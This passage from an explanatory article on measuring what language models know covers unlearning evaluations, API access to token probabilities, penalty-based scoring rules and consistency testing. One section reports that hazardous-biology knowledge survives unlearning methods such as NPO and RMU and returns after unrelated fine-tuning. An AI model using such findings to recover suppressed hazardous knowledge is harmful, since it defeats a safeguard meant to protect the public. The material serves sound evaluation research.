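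The comparison between directions doesn't have this weakness. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When the researchers listed four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models could apparently recognise answers they couldn't produce, so their errors on reverse questions don't show that they lacked the link between the two names. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may often be of this kind, and that the right prompt would bring it out. This could be true of the Volvo question, which Gemma answered 1,000 times in the same wording.

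### Has a model forgotten, or does it only choose wrongly?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen. Developers often test it with multiple-choice questions and count a score near chance as success. A misplaced threshold or a reversed ranking can also produce a low score, so this test alone can't show that the knowledge is gone.

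Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, examined the logits alongside the accuracy. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and tested it on questions about hazardous biology. One method, NPO, trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. Another, RMU, pushes the model's activations on that text towards a random direction. These are the results for the two:

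| | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hazardous questions (chance is 25%) | 28% | 27% |
| Written answers that implied the correct one | 2% | 16% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 46% | 60% |

The methods look equally successful when judged by accuracy on the hazardous questions, but they affected the logits differently. NPO pushed the logits of all four letters down to similar low values and made nonsense tokens the most probable. RMU left the logits closer to those of the original model but changed how the letters ranked. Rescaling the four probabilities to sum to one would hide NPO's damage, but checking the option mass should reveal it.

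Neither near-chance score proves that the knowledge was gone. The model's written answers implied the correct answer 70% of the time before unlearning and still did 16% of the time after RMU. Fan and colleagues also trained the unlearned models on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, and accuracy on the hazardous questions rose again. A model can't learn biology from mathematics problems, so at least some of the knowledge must have survived. NPO resisted this recovery less well than RMU, although its written answers had appeared to reveal less of the knowledge.

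The scoring rule affects such recovery tests too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that further training brought accuracy back to its original level under letter scoring, but not under scoring by the average log-probability of the options' words. Someone who used only the second rule might have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that if a model has really lost a fact, it should give correct and incorrect answers nearly the same probability. On a four-option test, the correct answer should then rank last about as often as first. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) records the rank of the correct option partly for this reason. A model that always ranked the correct answer last would score 0%, but anyone could recover the answers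 by choosing the least probable option.

Equal probabilities are only a rough standard, because a model that never learned a fact may still give some answers more probability than others. *Compared to What?* (2026) used a better standard, a matched model that never saw the facts. It measured the probability models gave to invented people's cities. In the GPT-2 version of the experiment, the model that had never learned the facts gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0. Every model that had unlearned them gave it a far lower one. Some of that drop came from general damage, which also affected people no model had learned about. But the log-probabilities of the forgotten people's cities fell by a further 8 to 10 in GPT-2, and a drop of 8 makes an answer about 3,000 times less probable.

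This comparison identified every unlearned model, including some that probes had classified as clean. Suppressing an answer so strongly leaves a trace of what the answer was. The test uses only output probabilities, but it requires a comparison model that never learned the fact. For facts that appear throughout ordinary training text, building such a model would mean repeating pretraining without them.

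Ordinary forgetting can also leave traces of a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another. The model stopped giving some facts it had learned from repeated statements in answer to any test question, yet those statements kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained. The model often gave the newest fact instead. A higher probability for a sentence is weak evidence of knowledge if no question leads the model to use the fact it states.

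Probabilities can even move in the opposite direction from the accuracy of written answers. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) made a model worse at solving selected problems, and the log-probability of its reasoning steps fell while that of the final answers rose. The unlearning appeared to work when measured by accuracy, but an evaluator who looked only at the final answers' probability would have concluded that it had failed.

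*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) points out that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while its activations still contain the information. It trains a decoder at each layer to write out what the activations hold. Whether such a result matters depends on what access people have to the model. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model can't train a decoder on its activations, so the more relevant test is what the model writes under varied and persistent questioning. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can train such a decoder.

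## Can a test that sees only answers measure doubt and partial knowledge?

An evaluator testing a closed model can read only what the company's service returns. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3 models return text without probabilities. To learn how sure such a model is, or whether it can rule out some of the options, the evaluator has to use its written answers. Teachers have always had the same problem with students, and they have several scoring rules for it.

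### Which services return token probabilities

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a November 2026 guide, programmers can get log-probabilities only by setting the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so their probabilities are unavailable. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but evaluators can get probabilities only for answers given without reasoning. Temperature has the same restriction, so greedy choice isn't available for Astra either.

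Where OpenAI does return probabilities, it returns them for at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position, according to *Create chat completion*, its reference page for such requests. Those 20 normally include all four option letters, unless the model is about to write a word such as "Sure" or "The". If a letter is missing from a full list of 20, its probability is at most 1/21, or about 0.05, because 20 other tokens are at least as probable. The log-probabilities cover only the tokens the model writes and their most likely alternatives, so an evaluator can't submit the text of an option and get its probability, as option-text scoring requires.

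Google has become less open. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service. Later, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of Google's developer forum reported that requests to two Gemini 3 preview models had suddenly begun to fail. J_Kvt asked on the forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that it was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities. An evaluator can therefore lose this measurement in the middle of a study.

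Some services still provide log-probabilities. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, obtained them from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The software library LangChain has a setting for requesting them from Together and Fireworks, two companies that run open-weight models for their customers.

### When guessing still pays

The simplest alternative is to let the model abstain and to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and an abstention earns nothing. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

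$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

This is above zero whenever *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With the usual penalty of 1/(*n* − 1) on a question with *n* options, the expected score becomes:

$$p - \frac{1-p}{n-1} = \frac{np-1}{n-1}$$

A blind guess has a *p* of 1/*n*, so its expected score is zero. But any partial knowledge makes a guess worthwhile. On a four-option question, a model that can rule out one option can expect 0.11 points from guessing among the other three, and a model that can rule out two can expect 0.33.

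This makes abstention a poor measure of doubt. Option probabilities sum to one, so the most probable of *n* options always has a probability of at least 1/*n*. A calibrated model therefore never raises its expected score by abstaining, however unsure it is, and any abstention reflects more caution than the rule rewards.

An evaluator who wants models to abstain when they are less than 50% sure must deduct 1 point for each wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, the deduction must be 3 points. Penalties of this size would also weaken the incentive to guess described by Kalai and colleagues.

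### Rules that reward partial knowledge

*Check The Scoreboard* compares ordinary accuracy with negative marking and five other schemes from educational testing:

| Scheme | What the model writes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | one answer, or an abstention | 1 if right, −1/(*n* − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining |
| Elimination | the options it thinks are wrong | the share of distractors it eliminates, or 0 if it eliminates the key |
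| Elimination with a penalty | the options it thinks are wrong | 1/(*n* − 1) for each distractor, −1 for the key |
| Confidence levels | one answer and a level | low: 1 if right, 0 if wrong; medium: 2 or −2; high: 3 or −6 |
| Stated probabilities | a probability for every option | the Brier score |
| Answering until correct | one answer at a time, with a notice after each wrong one | (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *r* is the number of options left when it picks the key |

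Some of these ideas are old. The paper credits elimination to Coombs and colleagues (1956), rewarding well-calibrated confidence to de Finetti (1965), and answering until correct to Wilcox (1982).

The penalty matters in elimination because, without it, a model that knows nothing can cross out two of four options at random and average 0.33, more than the 0.25 it would get for a random answer. With the penalty, crossing out options at random averages zero. Eliminating an option with probability *q* of being the key is worth (1 − *nq*)/(*n* − 1) on average, so a model should cross out every option with a probability below 1/*n*.

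The confidence levels also reward honesty, but only roughly. The expected scores for low, medium and high are *p*, 4*p* − 2 and 9*p* − 6, so low is best if *p* is below 2/3, medium between 2/3 and 0.8, and high above 0.8. A model that is 81% sure and one that is 99% sure should both choose high.

In an answer-until-correct test, the model keeps choosing until it picks the right option, and its score depends on how many attempts it needs. With four options, it scores 1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0 for one, two, three or four attempts, so blind guessing averages 0.5. If the model tries the options in the order it ranks them, the score shows where it ranked the correct one, while accuracy shows only whether it ranked that option first. But being told that its first answer was wrong may change the model's ranking, so its second answer may not be the option it originally ranked second.

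We can apply the rules to the four patterns of option probabilities from earlier, with B as the key. The table assumes that the model can report its own probabilities and always does what gives it the best expected score:

| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Split between two | Nearly flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative marking | 1 | −0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Elimination with a penalty | 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
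| Confidence levels | 3 | −6 | 1 | 1 |
| Stated probabilities (lower is better) | 0.001 | 1.93 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Answering until correct | 1 | 0 or 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Only the stated probabilities separate all four patterns. Under elimination, the nearly flat model beats the split one on this question by luck. It crosses out A, C and D because each is slightly below 0.25 (A is at 0.248). Over many such questions, it would average less than 0.1, while the split model would average about 0.6.

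### What happened when 31 models took the tests

*Check The Scoreboard* gave 31 models 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, though three models were too slow to finish SuperGPQA. To see whether a scheme measures something new, the researchers compared its ranking of the models with the ranking by accuracy. They made the same comparison for harmless changes to the accuracy test, since these also move models up and down. The results for ARC were:

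| | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, numbers in place of letters | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, shuffled options | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, reworded instructions | 0.93 |
| Confidence levels | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.86 |
| Answering until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination, with or without a penalty | 0.80 |

Negative marking and confidence levels changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. The other schemes changed it more, and the researchers conclude that those schemes test different abilities.

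But some of the change seems to come from individual models that failed at the unfamiliar task. GLM-4.6 ranked 14th by accuracy, with 96.6%, and 30th by stated probabilities, with a score of 0.483. Without this model, the correlation for stated probabilities rises from 0.86 to about 0.91, close to the figure for reworded instructions. Llama 3.1 70B scored exactly zero with stated probabilities despite an accuracy of 88.5%, probably because the program couldn't read its replies.

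The accuracy test had a similar problem. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86.3% on it but 94.0% with negative marking. A score with penalties can't be higher than the share of right answers, so the model must have known at least some of the answers it got no credit for on the ordinary test.

Elimination scores also need careful interpretation because they can be low even when a model knows the answer. In the version without a penalty, a model can always match its accuracy by crossing out every option except its answer. Yet 29 of the 31 models scored lower on ARC with elimination than with accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first by accuracy, with 98.1%, but came 18th by elimination, with 0.904. It evidently could pick out the right answer, so its lower elimination score shows that it left distractors standing or crossed out correct options, and is weak evidence of what it knew.

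Models also differed in how often they abstained. Cohere's Command R+ abstained most often on all three benchmarks. On ARC, it scored 0.822 with negative marking. If it had answered every question at its usual accuracy of 89.0%, it would have scored about 0.853, so abstaining lowered its score. GPT-5 rarely abstained, which is the better strategy under this rule. All the models abstained little on ARC and MMLU and more on SuperGPQA, so they seem to recognize, to some extent, which questions are hard.

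### Which scheme predicted what users prefer?

The researchers also compared each ranking with Arena's, which is based on users' votes. The ranking from answering until correct usually agreed best with Arena's. Its advantage over the accuracy ranking was larger for mathematics and other technical prompts than for creative writing, as we would expect from a test of academic questions.

They suggest that users like models that respond well to correction. To test this, they had OpenAI's models and the open-weight models answer ARC questions, reflect once on each answer and decide whether it was right. They did not tell the models whether they had made a mistake. This version had a correlation of 0.89 with the Arena ranking, compared with 0.86 for answering until correct and 0.79 for accuracy. The result fits the explanation, but it comes from at most 22 models, and a different selection could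 change gaps this small.

The better agreement requires more tokens. On SuperGPQA, the median input for answering until correct was 45,695 tokens, compared with 1,602 for accuracy, and the median output was about three times as long. On ARC, where models rarely need a second attempt, the input only roughly doubled.

Giving a model the same questions under several schemes also lets researchers check for contradictions. The answer it picks in the accuracy test shouldn't be among the options it eliminates, and no other option should have a higher stated probability. Within a family of models, larger ones and those that reason before answering were generally more consistent. A contradiction suggests that at least one of the two replies is a poor guide to what the model knows, but it doesn't show which.

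### Asking again with altered options

Repeating a question is another way to look for doubt without probabilities. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) kept each question and its correct option but shuffled the options, replaced a distractor with "none of the above", or paired the correct option with a single distractor. Combining these changes gives a five-option question 26 versions, including the original.

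They tested four models on 1,273 medical exam questions. The first column gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in the original version, and the second gives the percentage it answered correctly in every version:

| | Original version | All 26 versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 73 |
| MedLlama3 | 74 | 18 |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 73 | 31 |
| BioMistral | 38 | 11 |

MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 scored nearly the same on the original questions, but BioMedical Llama3 was consistently right on many more of them. GPT-4o was far more consistent than either.

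Cavalin and colleagues argue that luck can't explain consistent success. A random guess among five options is right with probability 0.2, so the chance of ten right answers in ten trials is:

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$$

That is once in ten million. Even six or more right answers would occur in only 0.6% of cases.

Passing all ten trials is good evidence against random guessing but weak evidence against shortcuts, because the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and a consistent bias breaks that assumption. Suppose a model knows none of the answers but always picks the option that sounds most technical. If that option is correct on a fifth of the questions, the model will get those questions right in all ten trials. Shuffling can't expose this, because the correct option keeps its wording in every version. "None of the above" is also never correct in these versions, so a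 model that avoids it, as the ones Kadavath and colleagues tested did, has one fewer option to consider.

The researchers also calculate that a model needs a success rate of about 0.9999 per trial to be sure of ten right answers out of ten. But a model with a rate of only 0.93 would still pass about half the time if the trials are independent. The strictest standard, 26 right answers out of 26, can also miss knowledge that is almost reliable, because a model with a rate of 0.97 would fail at least one trial on more than half the questions.

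The final score, CoRA, multiplies a model's accuracy by one minus the drop between the two columns. For MedLlama3, this is roughly 0.74 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.33. A blind guesser on five-option questions would get 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.16, although it would almost never answer a question correctly in every version. The share of questions answered correctly in all versions is easier to interpret.

Averaging over the versions has a different problem, because questions with fewer options are easier to guess. Of the 26 versions, ten have five options, eight have three and eight have two. Random guessing would average 33% across them, compared with 20% on the original questions. This helps explain why BioMistral averaged 58% over all the versions but scored only 38% on the originals.

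### Stated and computed probabilities

Stated probabilities gave the most information in the comparison of the four patterns, but that assumed a model can report its own option probabilities. Liu and colleagues compared stated probabilities with computed ones on opinion surveys, which have no correct answers. They asked models to predict how a group, such as Democrats or people in a particular country, would answer each question. The model stated its probabilities by writing a percentage for every option, and the researchers computed the others by letter scoring.

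Across three open-weight models, the option with the highest stated probability differed from the option with the highest computed probability on an average of 37% of World Values Survey questions. For example, a model might write that most people in a country would choose B, but answer A when asked to reply as a typical person from that country.

The two also differed in how widely they spread the probability. The researchers measured this with normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. These are the averages for six models on three collections of survey questions:

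| | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|
| Computed probabilities | 0.32 |
| People's actual answers | 0.75 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.85 |

The computed probabilities were much too concentrated, while the stated ones were slightly too even but closer overall to the spread of people's answers. The two methods were about equally close to the most common human answer when the researchers looked only at the most likely option.

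Liu and colleagues call the computed probabilities the model's "behaviour" and the stated ones its "knowledge". "Behaviour" is a reasonable name in their test, because the prompt required a single letter and greedy decoding picks the most probable one. But this was their definition, and they did not check it against generated answers.

The second name is more doubtful, because a vague forecast can fit well without much knowledge. In one test, the prompt named no country, and the researchers compared OLMo 3.1 32B's percentages with people's answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia's answers were the second closest, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. People there spread their answers almost evenly over the options, so any even set of percentages would have been close.

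The researchers then tried a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. Its most likely option matched the model's most probable letter on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for the stated probabilities alone. It was slightly less accurate about the groups, with the average distance from people's actual answers rising from 28.8 to 33.8 on a scale from 0 to 100.

These results don't show which kind of probability is better for questions of fact. A good prediction of how a divided group will answer has to spread probability over several options, but a model that knows who wrote *The Origin of Species* should give nearly all its probability to Darwin. On factual questions, concentrated probabilities are a fault only if the model is wrong more often than those probabilities imply.

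The evidence on factual questions is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than computed ones. But in the reading-comprehension experiment described earlier, computed probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than written forecasts did. If a model returns only text, an evaluator can't compare the two but can still make a reliability table from the stated probabilities.
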